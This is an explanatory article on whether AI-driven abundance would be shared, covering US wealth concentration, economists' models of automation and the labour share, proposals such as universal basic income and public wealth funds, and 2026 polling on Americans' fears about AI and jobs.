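# Wealth inequality, fear of job loss and public attitudes to AI-driven abundance

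## What is AI-driven abundance, and what would sharing it mean?

AI-driven abundance is a state in which artificial intelligence makes goods and services so cheap or plentiful that everyone could live well if people shared the gains. Writers imagined worlds without scarcity long before computers. The current version of the idea comes mostly from people who build or invest in AI systems and expect machines to do much of today's paid work at a small fraction of the cost.

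An economy can produce enough for everybody and still leave many people poor, because a household can buy only what its earnings, its property or transfers from others will pay for. Arguments about abundance therefore tend to become arguments about who owns the machines, who lives on wages, and how money would get from the owners to everyone else.

### Who promises abundance

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an early version of the promise in March 2021. The title of his essay borrows from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which has made computing steadily cheaper. Altman expected prices in general to fall in a similar way. He reasoned that labour is the main cost at many points in the supply chain. If robots can use solar power to build a house from materials they mine and refine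 on site, he argued, the house costs little more than the rent of the robots. That rent is also low if other robots made them. His example assumes that the buyer already owns the land, which robots cannot make.

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) wrote that "even more power will shift from labor to capital", and that most people would end up worse off than today unless public policy changed. He proposed taxing companies and land, which he expected to hold most of the value in the new economy, and distributing some of the proceeds. A year later he discussed the plan with the tax economist William Gale in a webinar, which the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*.

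In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a nationally managed fund that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to American citizens, with AI companies supplying part of the starting money (Fortune, 2026). Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early OpenAI investor, told Fortune that AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030, and wondered why anyone would still pursue economic efficiency once "extreme abundance" had made it unnecessary.

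Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, prefers the phrase "universal high income". He was already using it in November 2023, when *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs* (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023) reported his forecast. In an April 2026 post, quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026), he wrote that cheques from the federal government are "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". He argued that they would not cause inflation because the extra output from AI and robots would far exceed the extra money.

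Prices depend roughly on how much money people spend and how many goods there are to spend it on, so if the government doubles the money while robots triple the goods, prices on average should fall. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Karl Widerquist (2026), a philosopher who has spent his career on basic income, called this "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking", though he did not call it impossible. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to India's finance ministry, went further in a reply that appears in Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* (2026). He expects AI to create new jobs, does not believe that output will outrun money and demand, and thinks the policy would bankrupt any government that tried it.

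Much of this disagreement is about size and timing, and Musk's two-sentence post gave neither an amount nor a date. Cheques can go out next month, but the extra goods will arrive only after the robots are built. If people spend their cheques on things robots cannot make more of, such as land in a popular city, the prices of those things can rise while other prices fall.

The promise sounds odd coming from Musk. In June 2026 his net worth passed $1.1 trillion when SpaceX first sold shares to the public, and the first day of trading added about $180 billion to it, according to Fortune (2026). The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him whether money was starting to lose its value just as he became a multi-trillionaire, and Musk replied, "Yeah, pretty much." The $180 billion came from a rise in the price of shares he owned, not from pay.

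### Income and wealth, labour and capital

Income is what a person receives over a period, such as a month's salary or a year's dividends. Wealth, or net worth, is the value of what a person owns at one moment, such as a home, savings, shares and retirement accounts, minus debts such as a mortgage, car loan or credit card balance. A newly qualified surgeon with student loans may have a high income and negative wealth, while a retired farmer may have little income but valuable land. Over time, people build wealth by saving income, and wealth produces more income through interest, rent and dividends.

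Wealth is much more unequal than income. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in publicly traded companies. They argue that earnings are less unequal than ownership because people have to do cognitive work in person and each has only one brain, which limits how much skill can vary, whereas a family can accumulate capital without limit and pass it on to its children.

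National income can be divided in a similar way, into a labour share and a capital share. The labour share is what employers and customers pay for work. The capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of capital, meaning buildings, machines, software and companies. Many people receive income from both, such as a teacher whose pension is invested in shares. AI could lower the labour share by doing work that firms now pay people to do, which would move income towards the owners of the AI and the machines used with it.

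For now, most American households live mainly on pay. Duprey (2026), in *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock*, reports wages and salaries at an annual rate of $13.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, against $4.7 trillion of personal income from assets. These figures show that pay matters more than asset income to household budgets, but they do not give the labour share because they leave out employers' benefit contributions and the profits that companies keep.

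They also show why cheap goods would not be enough. A family's purchasing power is its income divided by prices. If prices halve and its pay stays the same, the family can buy twice as much. If its pay halves too, it can buy only as much as before. If its pay stops, cheap goods are of little use to it unless it has savings, owns assets or receives a transfer.

### Who owns what in the United States

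The best running record of American wealth is the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which go back to 1989. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of households held 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share in the series (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The next 9% held 36.4%, the 40% below them 28.8%, and the bottom half 2.3%. The bottom half's share was 3.5% in 1989 and reached 4.1% in 1992. Because these households keep most of their wealth in mortgaged homes, their share fell below 1% after the housing crash of the late 2000s, and it has only partly recovered.

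Ownership of companies is even more unequal. The table below compares the top 1% with the bottom half. The net worth figures come from Beren, the financial asset figures from two Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis series (*Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* and *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Bottom 50%*), and the share ownership figures from International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The averages are Duprey's dollar totals divided by the number of households in each group, about 1.4 million in the top 1% and 68 million in the bottom half.

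| United States, second quarter of 2026 | Richest 1% of households | Bottom half of households |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all net worth | 32.5% | 2.3% |
| Share of all financial assets | 36.5% | 2.2% |
| Share of company shares and mutual funds | 50.9% | 0.6% |
| Average net worth per household | about $44 million | about $63,000 |
| Average holding of shares and funds | about $24 million | about $5,500 |

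"Company shares" here includes stakes in private firms as well as publicly traded shares. The figures exclude shares in retirement accounts, through which many middle-income families own stock. Outside those accounts, the richest tenth own 88% of household stocks, according to *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026). *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports from a separate Federal Reserve survey that only 19.0% of families owned individual shares directly in 2025, and that the typical holding among those families was $30,000.

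Global wealth is divided in much the same way. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the richest tenth of people own three-quarters of it and the bottom half own 2%. In the United States, a very rich country, the richest tenth hold about 69%, and the bottom half's share is about as small as it is worldwide. The comparison is rough because the Federal Reserve counts households and the Lab counts people.

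If AI raised the value of every company by 10%, a household in the top 1% would become about $2.4 million richer and a household in the bottom half about $550 richer, based on the averages in the table. If AI instead raised all pay by 10%, the median full-time worker, who earned $1,251 a week in the second quarter of 2026, would earn about $6,500 more a year before tax. It therefore matters a great deal to most families whether the gains from AI arrive as higher wages or as higher profits.

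Something like the first case is already under way. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33% of US household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with roughly 27% in early 2000 at the height of the internet boom, and attributes the rally to AI. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that the stock market has made families headed by someone aged 75 or older the country's wealthiest, while the youngest families lost wealth over three years. A crash would reverse part of this, and the people who gained the most would also lose the most in dollars.

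The quarterly figures are estimates. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes how the bank starts with a detailed survey of families conducted every three years, fills in the quarters between surveys, projects forward from the latest one, and uses the resulting shares to divide up national totals. The bank published the second-quarter figures on 18 September 2026, before it released the results of its 2025 survey on 9 October, so the record 32.5% probably rests on a projection from the 2022 survey. Revisions may change that figure slightly but are unlikely to close a gap of this size.

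In *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, points out two further limits of the accounts. They assume that every group holds the same mix of stocks, so they cannot show who owns the AI companies. They also count whoever is at the top in a given quarter, without following the same families over time. Zwick suspects that the recent widening within the top 1% reflects particular shocks, such as a run of very successful technology companies, more than a deep change in the economy. This doubt does not extend to the gap between the top and the bottom half.

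### Ways to share the gains

Plans for sharing differ in what they would hand out: cash, work or ownership. Six terms come up again and again.

- A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every adult or resident, with no work requirement and no means test, that is, no check on how much the person earns or owns.
- A negative income tax is a cash payment that shrinks as income rises, so that only people below a threshold receive a net payment.
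- A job guarantee is a public promise of paid work to anyone who wants it.
- Universal basic capital gives everyone an ownership stake in productive assets, where a UBI gives a payment.
- A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns pay for services or for dividends to residents.
- An AI dividend is a cash payment to the public, financed by taxes on AI companies or by shares in them.

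Real proposals mix these. OpenAI's plan combines a public wealth fund with a dividend. Musk's universal high income is a UBI whose level he hasn't specified. Altman has also floated "Universal Basic Compute" (mentioned in Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”*), which would give people a share of computing power. That makes it closest to universal basic capital.

The vocabulary is not settled either. The Basic Income Earth Network, an association of basic income researchers and advocates, published a note on a plan called the MOSAIC Model that uses "AI dividend" for the whole economic gain from AI. According to the note, the plan's two main mechanisms would capture about a quarter of that gain, enough for a lower-middle-class income floor. A higher floor would require windfall taxes, levies on AI, or land and inheritance taxes. In the following sections, "AI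 dividend" always means the payment.

### Will it come, will people share it, and would they like it?

People who argue about abundance often answer one of these questions as though it settled the others.

Whether abundance will come depends on technology and on how firms use it. Growiec and colleagues model full automation as a serious possibility, but they say AI's economic impact has so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They attribute this to slow adoption and the time companies need to invest and reorganise. Sanyal doubts the premise of AI-driven abundance altogether.

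Whether people will share the abundance depends on ownership, taxes and law, and cheap robots would not determine any of these. In 2021 Altman was confident about the technology but said that sharing its gains depended on policy. Musk's post goes straight from the technology to the sharing, although Congress would have to authorise the cheques and someone would have to decide their size.

Whether people would like the result depends on what they value. A family could receive a generous cheque every month and still miss the work, or resent depending on a government or a company for its living. So someone who tells a pollster that AI will be bad for people like them might think AI is overrated, expect its owners to keep the money, or just prefer to have a job.

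## Could AI make a country richer and most of its people poorer?

It could, if workers' share of national income shrinks faster than that income grows and most families own too little to make up the difference. Economists disagree about how much work AI will take over, how soon, and how much human work will stay valuable afterwards.

### How automation changes what workers earn

The usual starting point is a task model, in which production is a long list of tasks and firms give each task to the person or machine that does it most cheaply. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Pascual Restrepo developed the version that Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka draw on.

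Ten people in an insurance office might handle 100 claims a week by reading forms, working out payments, phoning customers and inspecting damage. If a program takes over the reading and the arithmetic, six people can handle the same 100 claims. Economists call this loss of work the displacement effect. The program also makes each claim cheaper to handle, so the insurer can cut its premiums. If twice as many people then buy insurance, the office needs twelve staff, and if customers spend the money they save on something else, other firms need more workers. This is the productivity effect. The program may also create new tasks, such as hearing appeals against its decisions.

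A program that costs almost as much as the four people it replaces hardly lowers premiums, so it creates little new demand anywhere. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones therefore argues that workers should fear AI that is only slightly better than people more than AI that is vastly better. He expects the savings to be large where AI works at all, because computers are fast and electricity is cheap compared with wages.

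Automation also raises the incomes of people who own the machines. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021) argue in *Uneven Growth* that new technology increases inequality by raising capital incomes as well as the pay of highly skilled workers. So an office that employs more people after automating may still pay out a smaller share of its income in wages.

### When income grows by half and pay falls by a quarter

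Suppose a country's national income rises by 50%, from 100 to 150, while its labour share falls from 60% to 30%. Total wages then fall by 25%, from 60 to 45, and income from capital rises from 40 to 105.

Total pay falls if the labour share shrinks by a larger factor than income grows. If the share falls from 60% to 30%, for example, income must double to keep total pay the same. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, includes an extreme scenario in which the labour share drops from 60% to 45% by 2030. Income would then have to grow by a third to keep total pay steady. Growth in that scenario reaches 15% a year, and at that rate income would grow by a third in a little over two years. But nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed, and a recovery in total pay would not help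 them directly.

The effect on a household depends on what it owns. Suppose the country has 100 households and an average income of $100,000 before the change, and every household's pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000. The table compares two ways of dividing the capital. In the first, the poorest 50 households own 2% of it, the next 40 own 29% and the richest ten own 69%, which is roughly how net worth is distributed among Americans. In the second, the figures are 1%, 11% and 88%, which is closer to how company shares are distributed.

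| Average household income, before → after | Capital divided like US net worth | Capital divided like US share ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest 50 households | $61,600 → $49,200 (−20%) | $60,800 → $47,100 (−23%) |
| Next 40 households | $89,000 → $121,100 (+36%) | $71,000 → $73,900 (+4%) |
| Richest 10 households | $336,000 → $769,500 (+129%) | $412,000 → $969,000 (+135%) |

The bottom half loses in both columns, so whether most people become poorer depends on the 40 households above them. Those households gain a lot if their wealth earns the same return as everyone else's, but barely gain if the gains go to company shares. If they owned less than about 9% of the capital, nine households in ten would lose while the economy grew by half. In reality pay is unequal, so a well-paid family with few investments would need more capital than this to break even. The example also leaves out taxes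 and transfers, which could reverse any of these losses.

### A model of three futures

Growiec and colleagues ask where the labour share would end up in the long run. In their model, output requires two things: physical capital (K), meaning machines that do things, and cognitive work (S), meaning the instructions that guide them. Cognitive work comes from people (H) or from AI:

Y = F(K, S), where S = G(H, AI)

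Machines and instructions complement each other. An idle factory gains nothing from more instructions if it has no machines to carry them out, and more machines are of little use without instructions. The futures differ in how well AI can stand in for people inside S. The paper expresses this as

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

where β is the weight on human work. If ω is below zero, people and AI need each other. If ω lies between zero and one, AI can do the cognitive work alone, and at exactly one the two are perfect substitutes.

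Growiec and colleagues assume that the supply of AI grows faster than the supply of human thinking. Each factor earns more when it is scarce, so income goes to the scarcer one.

| Future | Who is scarce in the end | Long-run labour share | Long-run inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays a tool | People | Settles at a substantial level | Rises at first, then returns towards its level before AI |
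| AI fully automates some essential tasks | People, in the remaining tasks | Settles at the same level | Rises for longer, then also returns |
| AI automates every essential task | Machines such as chips and robots | Falls towards zero | Rises towards the inequality of capital ownership |

The share of income that goes to AI software falls towards zero in all three futures, because software can be copied onto any suitable hardware and so becomes abundant. It might earn enormous sums for a while, but under full automation the lasting gains go to the owners of the chips and robots it runs on.

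Wages can rise even as the labour share falls, and Growiec and colleagues describe the impoverishment of workers as *relative*. In their equations, the wage depends partly on how much machinery there is for each unit of thinking. If AI multiplies the thinking faster than firms can build machines, the pay for human thinking can drop. Once the machines catch up, pay levels off if AI is a perfect substitute for people. If some difference remains, pay can rise again, though more slowly than output. Growiec and colleagues expect a split among workers. People in tasks that resist automation may earn much more, while people in tasks that AI can do will earn no more than the AI costs. If a program translates a page for ten cents, a translator offering the same quality cannot charge a dollar.

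In the model, if physical capital is scarce enough to eventually take nearly all income, only policies that spread its ownership or redistribute its returns can do much about inequality for long. Universal basic capital spreads ownership. A universal basic income redistributes returns if a tax on capital funds it and the payment grows with capital income. Taxes on consumption, land or energy also help, but Growiec and colleagues rate their effects as weaker or less certain. A tax on the use of AI models could reduce inequality early on, while AI software earns a large share of income, but would matter less as that share fell.

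The result assumes that markets pay each factor roughly what it contributes, that inequality within each factor stays constant, and that AI remains under human control. It does not estimate when the change would happen or how large it would be. It also assumes that the country's residents own the machines. If foreigners own them, the payments go abroad, and residents can become more equal simply because the richest of them receive less. The hopeful futures differ from the unequal one in whether they assume that any essential task will always need a person.

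### What full automation would do to capital

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider the case where no such task is left. They start with the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow through the generations because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Someone with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States.

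Robots that can build, run and repair other robots would remove this brake. Capital could grow without more workers, so its return would stay high and the share of income going to its owners would approach 100%. Income would be about as unequal as ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel expect the Gini coefficient for income to settle around 0.95 if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich kept saving a larger share and earning higher returns, inequality would continue to rise.

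They also doubt that middle-income families' wealth would protect them. Much of that wealth is in their homes, which contribute nothing to making chips or robots. The fastest-growing companies are often private, so ordinary savers cannot easily invest in them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would suffer too, because they have grown quickly by combining imported machines with underused workers, who would no longer be an advantage.

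Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital, or at least on the income from it, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be worldwide because owners can send new investment elsewhere. The faster capital grows, the faster they can shift their holdings this way. An investor who shifts all new investment from one country to another needs around a decade to have twice as much there at a 5% return, while one year is enough at a 100% return.

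In the main economic reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht (2026) agrees that AI could raise capital's share of income, even to 70% or 80%, but thinks 100% requires extreme conditions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or the return on capital must stay above what savers demand however much capital there is. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine must earn 33% a year indefinitely, or investment eventually stops.

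Albrecht also argues that the tax would hurt workers. Savers who receive less after tax will save less, firms will have less equipment, and wages will fall. He sees a contradiction in the essay, because its prediction of exploding inequality assumes that capital responds strongly to returns, while its case for the tax assumes that capital barely responds. Global coordination would prevent owners from moving their capital abroad but would not make them save.

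This objection is strongest while wages still make up a large part of income. As the labour share approaches zero, there is less pay for the tax to reduce, and a transfer financed by the tax would be worth more to most families than the wages they lost. Albrecht's case for a stopping point is reassuring about the extreme outcome, but the worked example above already has a capital share of 70%. The effect of that share on pay depends on how the economy reaches it. Wages rise, even as the labour share falls, if firms simply add equipment and give each worker more to work with, but they can fall if machines take over workers' tasks.

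The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions the premises. In *Dos Capital*, he accepts that the conclusion follows if people keep control of AI and property rights survive, but he thinks both are unlikely in a world where machines can do everything. He also argues that very unequal wealth need not matter if everyone has plenty, and that a small tax on such a huge economy could support all of humanity. He concedes that wealth can buy political power, which is a reason to care who owns the capital even when nobody is poor. Tom Holden, whom he quotes, would tax consumption instead, to avoid discouraging investment. In a note added to their essay, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax shared out equally would be efficient in a simple version of their economy, but say that ownership would still become completely concentrated. The choice between the two taxes therefore depends on whether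 the goal is to limit differences in living standards or to spread ownership.

### Why the effect could be small, slow or good for workers

Acemoglu himself estimates that AI will raise US output by only 1.1% to 1.6% in total over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* He multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI takes over by the average cost saving on that work. For instance, if AI took over tasks worth 5% of the economy and made them 30% cheaper, productivity would rise by about 1.5%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* notes that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and got a very different answer.

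The answer to this dispute therefore depends on those numbers and the period they cover. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objects that Acemoglu's paper leaves out gains from better science because they might take longer than ten years to arrive. In a July 2026 essay, which 虎嗅网 carries in Chinese as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), Acemoglu still expects AI to be able to replace less than 5% of work entirely over the next decade. As a warning, he cites the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which reached 95% accuracy in 1997 but brought consumers almost no gains for two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor targeting and compatibility problems.

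Even small gains from AI could be shared unequally. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) predicts that AI will widen the gap between capital and labour income, although he expects it to increase inequality less than earlier waves of automation did. If output grows by only 1.5%, a fall in labour's share of income from 60% to 59% is enough to leave total pay slightly lower than before.

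A more optimistic argument rests on bottlenecks, the tasks that machines cannot do and that limit the rest of production. In the eighteenth century, 80% to 90% of American workers farmed, and fewer than 2% do now. Benjamin Jones notes that real income per worker nevertheless rose about 25-fold and that workers still receive about two-thirds of national income. Farm machines made maize cheap, at about ten cents a pound at the farm, but a one-pound bag of corn chips sells for about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing and shops, where people still do much of the work. Families who own no farm machinery also benefit, because they spend less on food.

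Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, calls such tasks weak links. In his Stanford (2026) slides, he estimates that suddenly having unlimited software would make Americans only about 2% richer, because software makes up 2% of the economy and everything else would still need doing. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this idea into a model based on US data since the 1950s. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the model's forecast that output will be 4% higher by 2040. Jones also helped write the Anthropic paper with 15% growth, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 15% comes from an extreme scenario that assumes AI will do almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

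A talk on the model by Jones and Tonetti shows how much the split of income between labour and capital depends on the last few tasks. Labour's share goes to zero if machines eventually do everything, while capital's share goes to zero if people permanently keep some tasks. In the baseline, where human tasks keep dwindling but never disappear, capital keeps about a third of income. Benjamin Jones agrees that workers would receive a vanishingly small share under full automation. He thinks full automation is far off, because AI would have to master all physical and cognitive work and people would have to want robots to serve them in almost everything.

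Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and that their pace will determine how fast society changes. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found better ways to run them. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effects on American productivity and jobs still appear small, which fits a slow start.

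A slow transition could still leave workers with a small share of national income, but it would give them more time to move to other jobs and governments more time to change taxes. How much the extra time helps workers depends on whether other jobs exist. After threshing machines took away their winter work, many English farm labourers rioted in 1830, destroying machines and burning buildings. Benjamin Jones reports that there were few or no riots in areas with more alternative work.

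## What do people expect AI to do to jobs and inequality?

The public is less divided than economists about what AI will do to jobs. In nearly every country where pollsters have asked, more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it, and Americans are among the most pessimistic.

### Growth without jobs

Between 22 and 28 June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults what AI would do to the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Seventy-one percent expected fewer jobs, 5% expected more, 10% expected little difference, and 14% were unsure (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Two years earlier, 64% had expected fewer jobs.

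The polling company Gallup and Bentley University ask a similar question about the next ten years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% expect fewer jobs, up from 73% in 2025. The Gallup and Pew results may be closer than they look, because people in the Pew survey could say they weren't sure. Among Pew respondents who gave a definite answer, 83% expected fewer jobs.

People can expect AI to speed up economic growth without expecting it to create jobs. In October 2026 the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience launched a monthly index of American opinion on AI. They polled more than 7,300 adults online between 1 and 26 October and scored each statement as the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a score of +10 for the statement that AI will lead to faster economic growth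 and −30.4 for the statement that it will create more jobs. Growth was the only one of the six measures with a positive score. Besides jobs, the others were AI's effects on society and on quality of life, and support for AI development and for new data centres.

This gap is better described as one between output and work. Berkowitz describes it as one between what people think AI will do collectively and what it will do to them individually, but a person can believe that AI will destroy jobs without fearing for their own. On balance, people expect something like the country in the worked example above, where output rose by half while total pay fell by a quarter. The scores don't show how many people had no opinion, since a score of +10 could mean 50% against 40%, or 30% against 20%.

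A survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), seems to contradict the growth figure. Of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed between 17 February and 20 March 2026, only 19% expected AI to have a positive impact on the economy, while 57% expected a positive impact on medical research. The wording probably explains much of the difference from the growth figure. "Faster economic growth" refers to output alone, whereas "the economy" may also make people think of jobs, wages and prices. People are pessimistic about jobs however pollsters ask, but they seem to be optimistic about the economy only when asked about growth.

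### Young adults have become as worried as their elders

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned.

| More concerned than excited (US adults) | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
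| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

Almost all of the overall increase came between 2022, when the figure was 38%, and 2023. The total has hardly changed since 2023, but concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Figures for the age groups are noisier than those for the whole sample, though shifts this large are unlikely to be chance. The share of adults under 30 who are mainly excited has fallen from 25% in 2021 to 11% now.

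Their expectations about jobs have changed in the same direction. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose from 58% to 63%. Gallup reports an even sharper rise among adults under 30, from 62% to 75% in a single year. The share of that group who expected AI to add jobs fell from 14% to 5%. People aged 45 to 59 are the most pessimistic of the groups for which Gallup gives a figure, at 84%, up from 75%. This may be partly because many of them are too young to retire and would find it hard to start again in a new occupation.

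Gallup also found in 2026 that 39% of all adults think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 and close to the 40% of 2023. But among young adults, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

Jobs are probably not the only reason young adults are concerned about AI. Pew surveyed another 5,273 American adults between 12 and 18 October 2026, and *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that young adults are behind a rise in worries about AI's effects on the environment and on education. The general question of whether people are more concerned than excited about AI does not distinguish these worries from each other or from worries about jobs.

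### Who people think will gain

From 11 to 16 June 2026, Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal advocacy group, and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,533 American adults in the workforce who would benefit from widespread use of AI at work. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 51% said the benefits would go only or mostly to business owners and executives, 6% said mostly or entirely to workers, and one in seven expected nobody to benefit. The survey left out retired people, who depend more on savings and pensions than on pay.

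Workers with higher incomes and more education are more hopeful about what AI will do to their own jobs. About four in ten of those earning more than $100,000 thought AI would help them with their work and improve their job, as did 46% of those with a college degree. The figure was 19% for workers with a high school education and, according to Semafor, also 19% for those earning less than $50,000. One in ten of these low-paid workers thought AI would replace their job altogether, compared with one in twenty high-paid workers. Black workers were more likely than white workers to expect this, at 12% against 4%.

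One reason for the divide may be that people at different pay levels encounter AI differently. Half of the workers who earn less than $50,000 and have no college degree never use it at work, while 80% of college graduates use it at least occasionally. An accountant who asks a chatbot to check a spreadsheet can see how it helps her, while a warehouse worker is more likely to encounter AI as something the company buys, and perhaps as a reason to hire fewer people. Better-paid families are also more likely to own shares, so they would receive some of the profits even if their own pay fell.

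The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, reported a similar divide in *Built on Shared Knowledge* after surveying 1,041 people in 64 countries. Among financially comfortable respondents, 59% believed they would personally benefit from AI, compared with 40% of those who were struggling. With an average of only about 16 respondents per country, nobody can tell whether the divide comes from people's own finances or from the kind of country they live in, though the American figures suggest that personal finances matter.

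### Fear for the country and fear for oneself

American adults are gloomier about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 16% expected AI to be positive for society and 40% expected it to be negative. For their own lives, 23% expected a positive effect and 31% a negative one.

*AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* reports a poll of 6,594 people on 11 March 2026 by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests campaign messages for Democrats. Concern was lower when the questions were about respondents' own families or people like them. Of those polled, 79% were concerned that young people entering the workforce would find fewer jobs because of AI, and 77% that AI would eliminate whole industries faster than new ones could replace them. Smaller shares were concerned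 about lower wages for people like them (72%) and a job loss in their own family within a year (56%).

People can, without contradiction, expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and expect to keep their own. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, nine in ten workers would be right to expect both. People also know which parts of their own work a program would struggle with, such as calming an angry customer, but know less about other people's jobs. Wishful thinking may still play a part, but the surveys can't show how much, because hardly any ask the same person to estimate both how many jobs will disappear and their chance of losing their own.

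Estimates of personal fear range from one worker in twenty to more than half of the public, depending on the question:

| Survey | Respondents | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwork Collaborative, June 2026 | US workers earning over $100,000 | AI will replace my job | 5% |
| Groundwork Collaborative, June 2026 | US workers earning under $50,000 | AI will replace my job | 10% |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Internet users in 64 countries | My job will be automated within a decade | 40% |
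| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Employed US adults | I am worried about losing my job or some of my hours to AI | 41% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | US adults in online panels | I am concerned that I or a relative will lose a job to AI within a year | 56% |

The results vary partly because expecting something is different from worrying about it. A driver may think there is a one in ten chance that a robot will replace him and still worry about it every night. The Annenberg question also includes shorter hours, and the Blue Rose question includes relatives. Worry also differs by party. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats were worried, compared with 32% of employed Republicans.

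The Blue Rose figure also conflicts with another Blue Rose result. When the firm asked about losing a job in the next year without giving a cause, only 52% were concerned that this would happen to them or someone in their family, four points fewer than were concerned about losing one to AI. Anyone concerned about losing a job to AI should be at least as concerned about losing one for any reason, so some respondents must have answered inconsistently. With more than 6,000 respondents, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

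Naming a cause probably makes a loss easier to picture. "Losing a job because of AI" may remind people of a news story or a program their employer has just bought, while "losing a job" is vague. Psychologists have similarly found that people often rate a detailed event as more likely than a general event that includes it. The other questions on Blue Rose's list also mention AI, and people who have just agreed that it threatens young workers and whole industries may find it awkward to say that it doesn't threaten their own family.

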